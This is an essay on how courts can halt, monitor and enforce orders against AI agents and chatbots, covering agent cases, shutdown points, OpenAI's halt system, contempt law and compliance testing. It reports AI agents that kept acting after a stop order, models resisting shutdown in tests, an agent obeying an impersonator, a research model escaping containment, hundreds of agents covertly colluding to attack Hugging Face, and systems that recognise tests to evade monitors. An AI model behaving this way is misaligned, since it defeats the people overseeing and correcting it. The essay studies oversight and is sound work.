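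Brown said he then told his agent to "Stop working" and "DISABLE ALL CRONS", meaning its scheduled jobs. He admitted that his agents kept using Capconvert's information, but blamed a "background process remaining alive" and said he had taken no active part. On July 28, a federal magistrate judge found that he and Signyl had violated the order. The order expressly covered agents like his, so he had a duty not to use them. The judge wrote that the distinction between his own actions and his agent's "rings hollow".

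Brown also argued that he was "merely a lay person". The judge found nothing to suggest that he had asked a technical expert whether his way of complying would work. Brown and Signyl must also explain why the court should not hold them in contempt for resisting a forensic examination of one of his devices. It is unclear whether the court has punished them.

The ruling is strict, but if an agent's work didn't count as a violation, a defendant could evade almost any order by leaving an agent running. The ruling also depends on how the judge worded the order. If the order had only told Brown not to use Capconvert's information, he would have had a better argument that he hadn't used it. Because the order banned "interacting with" the agents, Brown arguably violated it even by typing "Stop working". A judge should make an exception for the steps needed to shut an agent down.

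### Why one instruction may not be enough

An agent's program keeps calling a model and carrying out its tool requests until the task is done. An instruction to stop reaches the model as one more piece of text. If a user has three agents running in separate windows and tells one to stop, the other two carry on.

Cron is a common tool for starting programs at set times, such as 2 a.m. every night. Deleting a scheduled job prevents future runs but doesn't end one already in progress, which may be what happened to Brown. He also described some of the activity as "residual self-audit artifacts". If he meant that the agent was checking its own earlier work, the agent may have had to open the files the order had put off limits.

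A written rule may not have worked any better. *A bot maybe accessed a former employer's trade secrets* (2026) describes a document in the court record that was apparently a prompt for Brown's agents. It told them to stay out of Capconvert's files, called this "the most important rule you have", and said the agent reading it had broken the rule on February 26. Another bot "disputed" that any access had happened.

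In tests, some models have also resisted being shut down, even when instructed to allow it. Other agents obey too readily. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A defendant should therefore stop an agent with controls that the agent can't change, for example by ending its program and cancelling its passwords and keys.

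### Six places to intervene

Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt a running agent. Different firms usually control them, and none of them stops everything.

| Place | Who usually controls it | What continues if only this stops |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Connections to tools | Deployer | The program, which may try again or use another tool |
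| The agent's server | Deployer or cloud company | The model, for its other users, and the agent if someone restarts it elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model provider | The agent's program, including requests it has already sent to tools |
| Processors | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, because export controls cover getting them, not running them |
| Power | Utility or data center | Anything on other machines, such as an order a shop has received |

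An agent's connections to tools are often the best place for a court to start, because cutting one does the least damage to the agent's other work. An agent without a password for the company's bank can't make a payment there, but it can still answer customers. However, it is hard to find every route an agent could use to take a prohibited action. An agent that loses its email account may still be able to send the same text in a calendar invitation.

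A model provider can usually refuse requests from one customer's agent without switching off the servers that its other customers use. Intervening at the processors is much less precise. Researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless someone regularly renews their authorization. But somebody would have to decide when to refuse a renewal, and a chip that serves many customers would stop for all of them.

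Perez examined 40 AI laws, standards and company policies and found none that provides for stopping an agent at several places at once. None of those in force covers the agent's server, the processors or the power supply. Under the EU's AI Act, a business that has reason to think a high-risk system it uses is dangerous must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities, but nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running.

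A court doesn't need a special AI law to intervene at any of these places, because it can order a defendant to use whatever controls it has. However, the defendant may control only two or three of these places.

### An agent that orders supplies

Suppose a chain of dental clinics uses an agent to buy gloves, anesthetic and other supplies. The agent's program runs on a rented server, calls another company's model, and logs in to a dozen suppliers' websites. A rival says that its price list was stolen and that the agent relies on it, and a judge orders the chain to stop using the agent immediately.

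- At 10:00 a.m., the judge signs the order. Nobody at the chain knows about it yet, so the agent keeps buying.
- At 11:00, the chain's lawyer phones the IT manager. In the past hour, the agent has placed eight orders and put five more in a queue.
- At 11:10, the manager cancels the key that connects the program to the model. The model makes no more decisions, but the program sends two of the queued orders anyway.
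- At 11:20, she shuts down the server. The cloud company's software treats this as a breakdown and starts a replacement, which sends the other three.
- At 11:40, she turns off automatic restarts and changes the agent's passwords at all the suppliers. It can't place any more orders.

By then, 13 purchase orders have gone out since the judge signed the court order, five of them after the chain learned of it. If the manager had changed the passwords to the supplier accounts first, those five would have stayed in the queue. She was right to change the passwords instead of closing the accounts, because her staff now need the accounts to cancel purchase orders.

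They spend the afternoon doing that. Nine suppliers cancel, but four have already shipped the goods. Nobody notices that the agent signed up in the spring for a monthly delivery of gloves. The subscription runs on the supplier's computer, so stopping the agent doesn't stop it, and the next box arrives on the first of the month.

The last payment is a bank transfer for one of the four shipments. The agent scheduled it for 30 days after the order, and the bank will send it even if the agent no longer exists. The supplier has delivered the goods, so the chain owes it the money. If the judge banned every payment the agent had set up, the chain would have to break its contract with the supplier or find another way to pay. A better order would require the chain to list all pending payments within a day or two and have a person approve or cancel each one.

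### Stopping safely and keeping the evidence

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar that lets them "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act doesn't define a safe state, and Perez found no other AI law or standard that does.

Older industries have had to work out in detail how to stop safely. Operators can't simply switch off a chemical plant, because a sudden halt may release heat, pressure or toxic gas that the running process contains. When an American court stops a dangerous workplace operation, federal law therefore allows people to stay if they are needed for a "safe and orderly" shutdown. Machinery standards distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop before cutting the power.

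A judge faces a similar choice with an agent. If the agent is breaking into a hospital's computers, someone should cut it off immediately. If it is moving patients' records between databases, a sudden stop could leave a record half in each, so it may be safer to let the agent finish the current record. The dental chain's agent is in a safe state when no purchase order is half sent, the staff have a list of everything still open, and somebody can order anesthetic by phone. If nobody can, the court's order could leave patients with toothache untreated.

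The defendant also has to preserve the logs, because cutting the power can destroy or corrupt them. They should be stored where the agent can't alter them. In the Capconvert case, conflicting statements from bots are poor evidence, but a computer's own record of who opened which file might settle the question. A defendant anxious to comply may also delete the agent, and the evidence with it, so the order should forbid that until an expert has made a copy. If the court also wants the defendant to destroy stolen data, the expert can keep a sealed copy until the case ends.

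Representative Lieu's bill would require companies to preserve a powerful model's weights and operating records when the government orders it shut down. A Chinese rule requires providers of human-like chatbots to store the records if they stop their service because of a major security threat.

None of this reverses what the agent has already done. It may have sent emails, changed records or paid people, so the claimant needs a separate order requiring the defendant to correct the records, recover the money and warn those affected. Some effects can't be reversed. If the dental chain's agent has emailed the stolen price list to twelve suppliers, the judge can order the chain to ask the suppliers to delete it, but they have already seen the prices.

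Perez suggests delaying some actions so people have time to step in, for example by holding a transfer before it becomes final or keeping deleted files recoverable. If the dental chain had held every order for two hours, its staff could have cancelled all 13 before any supplier received them. But the delay would also slow urgent orders. Perez would therefore limit it to actions that could do enough harm to justify the wait, with exceptions for cases where waiting is dangerous.

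### OpenAI's central halt

OpenAI can now stop its own research agents quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works:

1. A monitoring model checks what another model is thinking and doing, and can raise an alarm or pause the job.
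2. The monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores earlier permissions instead of checking every request afresh. OpenAI is trying to shorten it. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until Control Room is working again. This protects against a failed off switch. OpenAI's kill switch had already failed in September, when a research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

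Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. 凤凰网 reports that it doesn't cover the agents customers run on OpenAI's public services, which have their own shutdown procedures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages with different safeguards. A judge who wants to stop a customer's purchasing agent therefore shouldn't assume that OpenAI can do it in 35 seconds, but she could ask the company to demonstrate how long it takes.

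The system also works only on the model's output, so it can't recall anything an agent has already sent. If 700 agents each used a tool every five seconds, they could take 4,900 more actions in 35 seconds. Control Room needs a job number, so if a court order referred to "any agent using Capconvert's files", an engineer would first have to find out which jobs were using them.

### Finding out whose agents they are

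The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows that it can take days to identify whose agents are acting. Perez recounts that OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep isolated from each other. The agents found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later.

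During those four days, Hugging Face couldn't have asked a judge to restrain OpenAI, because it didn't know OpenAI was responsible. American courts often let a claimant sue an unnamed defendant and demand records that might identify it. But an order against an unknown attacker would not have stopped anything, because the attacker would have had no notice of it. Hugging Face's own defenses did more than a court could have, but they protected only Hugging Face, and the agents could have gone on to attack another company.

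OpenAI was also well placed to trace the agents because it had its own records of the test. A small firm whose agent runs on rented servers with another company's model might take much longer to trace it, and the victim might accuse the wrong company in the meantime.

OpenAI's initial account was also wrong. In July, the company described a single system that had strayed while pursuing its goal. Fuller reports on August 26 described hundreds of agents working together. A judge who relied on the July account might have ordered OpenAI to stop one agent and left hundreds running.

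The agents had been communicating through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. Perez notes that neither his list of six places nor any of the laws he surveyed covers this channel. Stopping one agent would not have removed the messages it had already left for the others, so an order about a group of agents should also cover whatever they use to communicate.

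### Keeping an agent off a website

Amazon wanted to stop an AI agent made by Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an Assistant that can shop on Amazon for its users. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow the company's AI products to use its store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon wanted a way to recognize the Assistant, but Perplexity declined to identify it with a "user-agent string", a line of text that tells a website what kind of program is visiting. Ballard Spahr reports that Amazon alleged the Assistant's requests looked like ordinary browsing and continued after several demands to stop.

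The March injunction banned the agents and also barred Perplexity from using any accounts to let them in, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Without the restriction on accounts, Perplexity could have opened new ones whenever Amazon blocked the old ones.

Perplexity could probably have obeyed the injunction without much trouble. According to the appeals court's description, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to go next. The company could have stopped its servers from sending instructions for Amazon's pages, leaving users to finish their purchases by hand.

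But the same design helped Perplexity win the appeal. The Ninth Circuit concluded that the users, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon. It also thought an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, and on September 10 the court left the ruling in place.

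The decision came a week after the one against Brown, but the two can be reconciled. Brown was responsible for what his agents did because he ran them, whereas Comet's users are the ones who tell the Assistant to shop. If other courts follow this approach, a website that objects to an agent may have to sue the people who use it. Shops are unlikely to want to do that, since it could mean suing thousands of their own customers.

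Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that the ruling covers only the federal anti-hacking law and California's version of it, so Amazon can still argue that Perplexity broke its terms of service or committed some other civil wrong. The court said that a company might be liable if its agent acted more independently or communicated more directly with the website's servers.

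If Amazon wins on one of those claims, the judge could order Perplexity to label the Assistant's requests instead of banning the Assistant from the site. Amazon could then block the Assistant without relying on Perplexity to keep it away. But the label works only if Perplexity attaches it to every request, and Amazon would have trouble spotting unlabeled requests because they would look like any other customer's.

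## How would a court know it had been obeyed, and what could it do if not?

A court usually learns from the company itself that it has obeyed an order. The deletion orders against Everalbum and Rite Aid, for instance, required each company to confirm in a sworn statement that it had destroyed its models. A judge who finds that a company disobeyed can fine it or jail its managers for contempt, but someone has to discover the disobedience first.

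A sworn statement makes lying risky, but it doesn't protect against honest mistakes. A manager may swear that her company has deleted a model without knowing that an engineer copied it to another server. She may also truthfully swear that a filter is running without knowing how often it fails.

Companies sometimes lie to courts about compliance. In Apple's dispute with Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, the trial judge found that Apple executives had lied under oath about how the company was complying (The Next Web, 2026). She could tell because she had also ordered Apple to hand over internal documents, and they contradicted the testimony. A judge can make a statement of compliance easier to check by requiring details, such as who searched for copies, which servers and backups they searched, and the checksum of each file they deleted.

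### What a clean test proves

Suppose a monitor asks a chatbot 3,000 questions about doses of medicine and gets no dangerous answers. If the chatbot's true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, each answer would have a 99.9% chance of being safe, and the chance that all 3,000 were safe would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The monitor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In general, after n tests with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3/n.

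A chatbot that gives 10 million dosing answers a day could pass this test even if nearly 10,000 of them were dangerous. To support a limit of 1 dangerous answer in 20,000, the monitor needs a sample of 60,000 answers with no dangerous ones. But a chatbot that fails half as often as the limit allows still has a 78% chance of giving at least one dangerous answer in 60,000, so a monitor who required a perfect score would usually fail a company that was obeying the order.

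The monitor therefore has to ask more questions and tolerate some failures, and some results will be inconclusive. If she finds two bad answers in 60,000, the rate she observed is below the limit, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 9,500. The judge should decide in advance whether the company has to prove that it is within the limit or the claimant has to prove that it is over, because whoever has the burden of proof will lose when the result is inconclusive.

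The arithmetic also assumes that the tests are independent. If the monitor asks each of 100 questions 30 times, and the chatbot's answer depends almost entirely on the wording, she has effectively run about 100 tests. If she finds no failures, she can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 3%.

A test result also applies only to the kinds of question the monitor asked. Suppose her questions are all in clear English, but 2% of real questions mix two languages, and the chatbot gets 1 in 20 of those dangerously wrong. Those failures alone amount to 1 in 1,000 of all answers, and her test can't detect any of them however many questions she asks. She could draw her questions from real logs instead, but people change what they ask, and some look for ways around a filter.

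### Systems that recognize a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests from clues such as how little the steering wheel moved while the car was on laboratory rollers. The cars met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides during the test but emitted up to 40 times that limit on the road. More laboratory tests would not have exposed this. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference in 2014 by driving the cars on roads with measuring equipment on board.

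Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator then tested updated cars on the road and found that they still polluted too much. The company confessed in September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 models. It later admitted that it had also used a software update to make some cars better at detecting tests.

A chatbot company could cheat in a similar way. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider that compares each incoming question with known test questions, sends the matches to the model it is supposed to be running, and sends the rest to a cheaper one. A model may also behave differently when tested even if nobody intended it to, because many models can distinguish artificial questions from real ones.

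The monitor can copy the West Virginia researchers' method. She writes new questions, keeps them secret, and asks them both from her official account and from ordinary accounts that other people opened. If the official account gets no bad answers and the ordinary accounts get 12 from the same number of questions, chance is a very unlikely explanation. If both kinds of account were equally likely to get bad answers, all 12 would go to the ordinary accounts only about once in 4,000 tries.

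### Is it still the model the court approved?

A company could show the court one model and serve the public another. Asking the chatbot what it is doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues found that models typically named only their family and developer, and that an instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often made them give the wrong name. Software that identifies a model from its writing style also has limits. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which it told different companies' models apart about 98% of the time. But when they tested it on a model and a compressed version of the same model, it was right about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

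Newer tests do better by comparing the replies with a reference copy of the model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to catch a provider that secretly answers some requests with a different model. It works in four steps:

1. The tester sends about 200 different prompts and collects the replies.
2. She runs the reference copy to calculate how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it.
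3. She adjusts for settings that an honest provider might have changed, such as how much randomness it allows, because these shift all the replies together.
4. She counts the replies that are still very surprising, and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce.

The researchers tried this on 26 services that appeared to be honest. For each service, at most 6.9% of simulated audits raised a false alarm. They then simulated a provider that swapped in another model for 10% of requests. The table shows the results for ordinary requests to a provider that claimed to be running Qwen3.8-27B, a Chinese open-weight model.

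| What the provider secretly used | Audits that caught it |
|---|---|
| Another company's model | 100% |
| A related model with a different design | 100% |
| A smaller related model | 99% |
| The previous version, served by an outside firm | 69% |
| The previous version, served by Qwen's own developer | 0% |

The last row matters most for a court, because a company that wants to evade an order probably still has the old version of its model. Doubling the number of requests to 400 didn't help, and when the old version answered 25% of requests, the test still detected it only 7% of the time.

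An alarm isn't proof of cheating either, so the monitor should treat it as a reason to inspect the servers. At the worst false-alarm rate, a year of monthly tests would have about a 58% chance of flagging an honest company at least once, if the errors were independent.

This kind of test requires the model's weights, so a court's expert would probably have to run the reference copy on the company's machines. The test may also miss the change a court cares about. A model that has stopped giving dosing advice may write almost exactly like the earlier version about everything else, so the test has to include questions about doses.

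Cai and colleagues got stronger evidence from the probabilities a model assigns to each word. Providers often withhold these probabilities, partly because outsiders have used them to work out how a model is built. Anthropic's interface didn't provide them in March 2025. A judge could order a company to give them only to the monitor.

### Proof from chips or mathematics

A company could also attach a zero-knowledge proof to each reply, which shows mathematically that a particular set of weights produced the reply, without revealing the weights. This takes a great deal of extra computing for a large model. A trusted execution environment needs less computing. It is a protected part of a chip that records which software it has loaded and signs the record with a key built into the hardware. But the company has to use suitable chips, and everyone has to trust the chip's maker. Researchers have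 broken into several earlier designs.

Either method could show that the company is running the file the court approved, but not that the file is safe. If the proof covers only the weights, it would remain valid even if the company changed the instructions or switched off the filter. The company might also run the approved model on the machines the monitor checks and a different model elsewhere, so the monitor needs to collect proofs through ordinary accounts too.

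### Logs and updates

If the monitor picks 3,000 real dosing answers at random from the company's logs and a pharmacist finds none of them dangerous, this supports the same limit of about 1 in 1,000, this time for the questions people actually asked. The monitor has to choose the sample herself, and each log entry should record which model, instructions and filter produced the answer.

She can also check whether the logs are complete. If she sends 200 questions from ordinary accounts and later finds every one in the logs, she can be 95% confident that no more than about 1.5% of such questions are missing. This works only if the company can't recognize her accounts.

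A test result applies only to the version the monitor tested, so the monitor has to check compliance again after every update. A new model may phrase a dose in a way the old filter doesn't catch, and a small change to the instructions can have the same effect. If a pharmacist takes ten seconds to grade an answer, 60,000 answers take about 167 hours, or four working weeks. A company that updates its chatbot every two weeks would release a new version before she finished grading the last one. The monitor could have software grade most of the answers and check a sample by hand, though the software will make mistakes too. The monitor could also run a short test after each small update and save the full one for new models.

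### A monitor inside the company

The best-known example of a resident technical monitor comes from the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft. A 2002 judgment required the company, among other things, to disclose how Windows communicated with servers, so that competitors could make compatible servers. The court appointed a technical committee of three software experts to monitor compliance. Microsoft chose one, the government side chose another, and those two chose the third. None could have worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the previous year unless both sides agreed. Microsoft paid for the committee and gave it an office on its campus. The members could interview staff and read source code.

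The committee and its staff had grown to 40 people by 2006, according to *Designing the Technical Committee* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They installed monitoring software in data centers and built tools to test Windows Vista before its release. When they found a serious error in Microsoft's technical documents, the company had seven days to respond. A court could have a similar committee at an AI company test each new model before the company releases it to the public.

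Even with all this access, compliance was slow. Microsoft expected to finish the documents in nine months, but the work took years because engineers who understood the systems had left and the company's records were poor. The number of people working on it grew from 10 to 800 by late 2008, and the court extended parts of the judgment well beyond the original five years. Arnao and colleagues regard the committee as a success, largely because of its access. They want a strong committee for Google too, though some of them work for DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, or the advertising company adMarketplace. But the delays they describe suggest that a good monitor can find a problem long before the company can fix it.

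A December 2025 judgment created Google's committee, after Judge Amit Mehta found that the company had illegally kept its monopoly in internet search. Google must share data with competitors and license some of its technology to them. The committee's five members include John Abowd, a former chief scientist of the US Census Bureau (MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026)), and the Yale professor Dirk Bergemann (Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*). The members may inspect Google's source code and algorithms. Google pays for the committee, and the two sides were soon arguing over the members' workload and fees, PYMNTS reports.

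Setting up the committee took months. Mehta appointed its first three members on January 21, 2026, but they couldn't fully begin work until March 30, after the two sides had negotiated their contracts. By May 4, nobody had signed the agreement that would let them see the source code, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ First Status Report on Google’s Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026). The committee had also asked in early April to interview a Google employee who understood security standards, and a month later Google still hadn't named one. This is the plaintiffs' account, but Mehta had allowed one year of the judgment's six-year term for setup.

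A chatbot company may replace its model several times a year, so a judge who wants a monitor should choose one early and have the confidentiality agreement ready. Otherwise, the first model the monitor examines may already be out of use. A committee on this scale makes sense only for a very large case. For one family's lawsuit, a part-time expert with a testing budget is more realistic.

Monitors also depend on outsiders to report problems. In May 2026, Google asked to see all the submissions from other companies that the committee had considered in making a recommendation. Judge Mehta limited Google's access mainly to those the committee had relied on, because he worried that companies would otherwise hold back information (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026)). Patients who report a chatbot's bad advice would similarly worry about the company reading their medical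 details.

A good monitor has to check whether a company's changes serve the purpose of an order, not just whether they match its wording. After the European Commission ruled against Google over Android phones, the company offered users a choice of search engines, as it was supposed to, but made competitors bid for places on the list. Arnao and colleagues say this favored the search engines that earned the most from each user over the ones people wanted. The choice did little for competition, and Google changed the design two years later.

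### Civil and criminal contempt

If the monitor reports that a company has disobeyed, a US judge can hold the company in civil contempt, which aims to make it comply or to compensate the claimant. Because the company can end the penalty by obeying, the claimant needs only "clear and convincing" evidence, a lower standard than in a criminal case. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience. A prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the disobedience was willful, and a defendant facing a serious penalty can have a jury. In the Apple case, the judge asked federal prosecutors to consider criminal proceedings.

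A daily fine is a typical civil penalty, but it has to be large enough to matter. A company that takes in $1 billion a month would cover a $100,000 daily fine with less than five minutes of revenue. Judges can make the fine grow. In 2023, a federal judge told Twitter to hand over data from Donald Trump's account or pay a fine that started at $50,000 a day and doubled daily. Twitter complied three days late and owed $350,000. After 20 days, it would have owed more than $52 billion.

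Fining a company for every bad answer its AI system gives is legally harder than fining it until it makes a required change. During a coal strike, a Virginia judge set fines for each future violation of a detailed injunction and eventually fined the miners' union more than $64 million. In 1994, the US Supreme Court ruled that $52 million of this was a criminal penalty, which the judge couldn't impose without a jury trial. A $50,000 fine for each dangerous answer about drug doses looks similar. Fining the company $100,000 a day until it has a filter running is much safer legally, because the company can stop the fines by switching on the filter.

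### When the company says it can't comply

A company can defend itself against civil contempt by showing that it cannot obey, since no fine can make it do the impossible. But it has to produce evidence of this, and courts expect it to have taken all reasonable steps to comply. The defendant in the Capconvert case, whose agent kept running, had apparently not even asked an expert how to stop it.

Courts are much less sympathetic when defendants cause their own inability to comply. Stephan Lawrence, a Florida businessman, put about $7 million into an offshore trust shortly before he lost an arbitration worth more than $20 million. A bankruptcy judge ordered him to bring the money back, and he said he no longer controlled it. An appeals court held in 2002 that he couldn't rely on an inability he had created himself. He spent more than six years in jail, until a judge decided that keeping him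 there wouldn't make him pay.

An AI company would be in a similar position if, after someone sued, it published its model's weights and then told the judge it couldn't recall the copies. Anthropic's inability to sort its users by nationality was different, because it had never had a reason to collect that information. Many cases will fall in between. A company that ignores complaints about children on its chatbot for years, and never builds an age check, has helped to create its own inability to screen them out, even if no judge had yet ordered it to act.

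Even when the company is at fault, fines can't bring back published weights. The judge can make the company compensate the claimant and do what is still possible, such as taking down its own download page. If the company defied an order by publishing the weights, prosecutors could also seek criminal punishment.

### The wording of an order and its purpose

A company may do exactly what an order says and still defeat its purpose. The Interior Department did something similar in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*. After Judge Martin Feldman blocked the drilling ban it had imposed following the Deepwater Horizon spill, the department replaced it with a new one. Feldman held the department in civil contempt and ordered it to pay the drilling companies' legal fees.

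The Fifth Circuit reversed him, over one judge's dissent, because he had blocked only the first ban. If he wanted to ensure that drilling resumed, he needed to say so in the injunction.

The Supreme Court is now considering the same problem in *Epic v. Apple*. In 2021, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to let app developers direct customers to other ways of paying, where Apple wouldn't collect its usual commission of up to 30%. Apple allowed links to these other payment options in 2024, but charged up to 27% on purchases made through the links. Since developers also had to pay for card processing, most had nothing to gain. The injunction didn't mention commissions, as Daring Fireball's *Supreme Court Agrees to Review Apple’s Petition Regarding Civil Contempt Finding* (2026) explains.

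Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that finding but sent the question of commissions back to her. On May 6, 2026, Justice Elena Kagan refused to pause the ruling (Reuters' *U.S. Supreme Court declines to pause order holding Apple in contempt* (2026)). On June 30, the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a judge can hold someone in contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit" when the injunction doesn't mention the conduct, or only for doing something it "clearly and unambiguously" forbids (U.S. Supreme Court's *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026)).

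Apple (2026) relies on a rule from the First Circuit, the appeals court for most of New England, that courts look only within an order's "four corners". Apple argues that a company should be able to read an order and know what will get it punished. Epic answers that there was "no fair ground of doubt" that Apple had deliberately tried to get around the injunction, and that Apple's standard would lead to endless "whack-a-mole" (Law360's *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*). Thirty-two states, the District of Columbia, Microsoft and Spotify have backed Epic (Levytam, 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*). As of early December, the Supreme Court had not ruled.

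Suppose a judge orders a chatbot company to run a specific filter on every reply about medicine, because the chatbot has been recommending dangerous doses. The company installs the filter and it works. Six months later, the company is still running the filter as ordered, but a new model starts putting doses in tables, which the filter can't read, and the dangerous advice returns.

Under Apple's standard, and probably under *Hornbeck*, the company is not in contempt, because the judge ordered a filter and the company has one. Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, much would depend on what the company knew. If an engineer had warned before the launch that the filter couldn't read tables, and a manager had replied that the order didn't cover them, a judge could treat that as deliberate evasion. If nobody had noticed, the company could reasonably say it thought it was complying. The monitor's access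 to internal messages might therefore matter as much as her test results.

If the Court sides with Apple, claimants will have to return to the judge for a new order whenever a new model makes the old order ineffective. She can change an injunction without holding anyone in contempt, but this may take months, and the company may have released another model by then. Epic's "whack-a-mole" complaint is more serious for chatbots than for app stores because a chatbot can change often without anyone rewriting its rules.

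A judge can avoid much of this by wording the order carefully. She could apply it to any later model the company offers in the same service, and forbid the company to release one until it has passed the dosing test the old model passed. Skipping the test would then violate a clear term, whatever the Supreme Court decides about an injunction's spirit. But a general ban on "any other means of achieving the same result" would be the kind of vague wording that appeals courts reject.

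## What would have to be in place before the order is made?

A judge can sign an emergency order in an afternoon, but engineers may need weeks or months to build an age check or a reliable off switch. The order's effect therefore depends mostly on what already exists. The company needs a working way to halt the system, and the law has to specify who may order a halt and on what grounds. That person needs evidence. If several firms control parts of the system, they have to act together. Somebody also has to decide when the system may run again. No AI law that Perez surveyed covers all of this.

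### Forty laws, standards and policies

Perez examined forty AI laws, standards and company policies, and only seven have binding provisions on stopping an AI system. These are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules and Vietnam's AI law. A provision counted if it lets a public authority order a halt, or requires a company to carry one out or to build the ability to halt into its system.

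Only the AI Act, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean laws deal with stopping a system while it is running. The others apply to the service around it. Under California's law, for example, a developer sometimes has to revoke a customer's license, but the system keeps running for other licensees.

The figure of seven out of forty somewhat overstates the gap. The forty include thirteen similar state laws on companion chatbots, and if those count as one, the figure is seven out of 28. Some of the others, such as the OECD's AI principles, have no legal force. Perez also left out laws about older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, so the count omits the power California used to suspend Cruise's robotaxis. It also omits the export-control law used to take Fable 5 offline.

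The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cover delaying or withholding a model, but not halting one that is already in use. In August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its policy. It paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules and moved the model to isolated test environments, but development continued.

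A company can shut down an AI system without having a policy for doing so, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew Fable 5 within hours. But without such a policy, a judge can't look up how long a halt would take or what else would stop. Microsoft's 2022 standard is more helpful because it requires the company's developers to state how long it takes to turn a feature off everywhere.

### Who may stop what under the EU's AI Act

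The AI Act divides the power to stop a system among several people and bodies. Most of these rules apply to high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.

| Who | What they may or must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Person overseeing a high-risk system | Interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure (Article 14(4)(e)) | The Act doesn't say |
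| Deployer | Suspend its own use, and tell the provider and the national authority (Article 26(5)) | It has reason to think the system is risky even when used as instructed |
| Provider | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system (Article 20) | It has reason to think the system breaks the Act's rules |
| National authority | Make the company correct, withdraw or recall the system, and step in if it doesn't (Article 79) | It finds that a risky system breaks the rules |
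| National authority | Make the company remove the risk (Article 82) | A high-risk system follows the rules but is still dangerous |
| National authority | Restrict, ban or recall the system (Article 83) | Formal faults, such as missing documents, persist |
| European Commission | Make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model (Article 93) | It considers this necessary and appropriate |

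The provider has to build the stop button and the deployer has to put someone in charge of it, but no public authority can order that person to press it. An authority can have the system recalled, which under the Act can mean disabling it, but a recall takes longer.

Suppose a bank discovers that its credit-scoring system rejects almost everyone over sixty. The bank must suspend the system and notify the provider and the national authority. Forty other banks with the same system can go on using it until they learn of the problem or somebody with wider powers acts. If the authority investigates and finds that the system breaks the rules, it can give the provider up to a further 15 working days to fix or withdraw it.

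The duty to act can also fall on a company with little ability to carry it out. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one, generally becomes its provider under the Act. The company that trained the model may still run it on its own servers, but it now owes the new provider only cooperation, information and reasonable technical access. Perez points out that the Act ties this help mainly to getting the system approved and contains nothing about helping to stop it.

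The EU AI Act does not yet require a stop button. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for many high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit, from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives a new deadline of 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The delay covers the duties in Articles 14, 20 and 26. Until December 2027, a European judge who orders a company to halt its hiring system can't assume that anyone has built a way to stop it.

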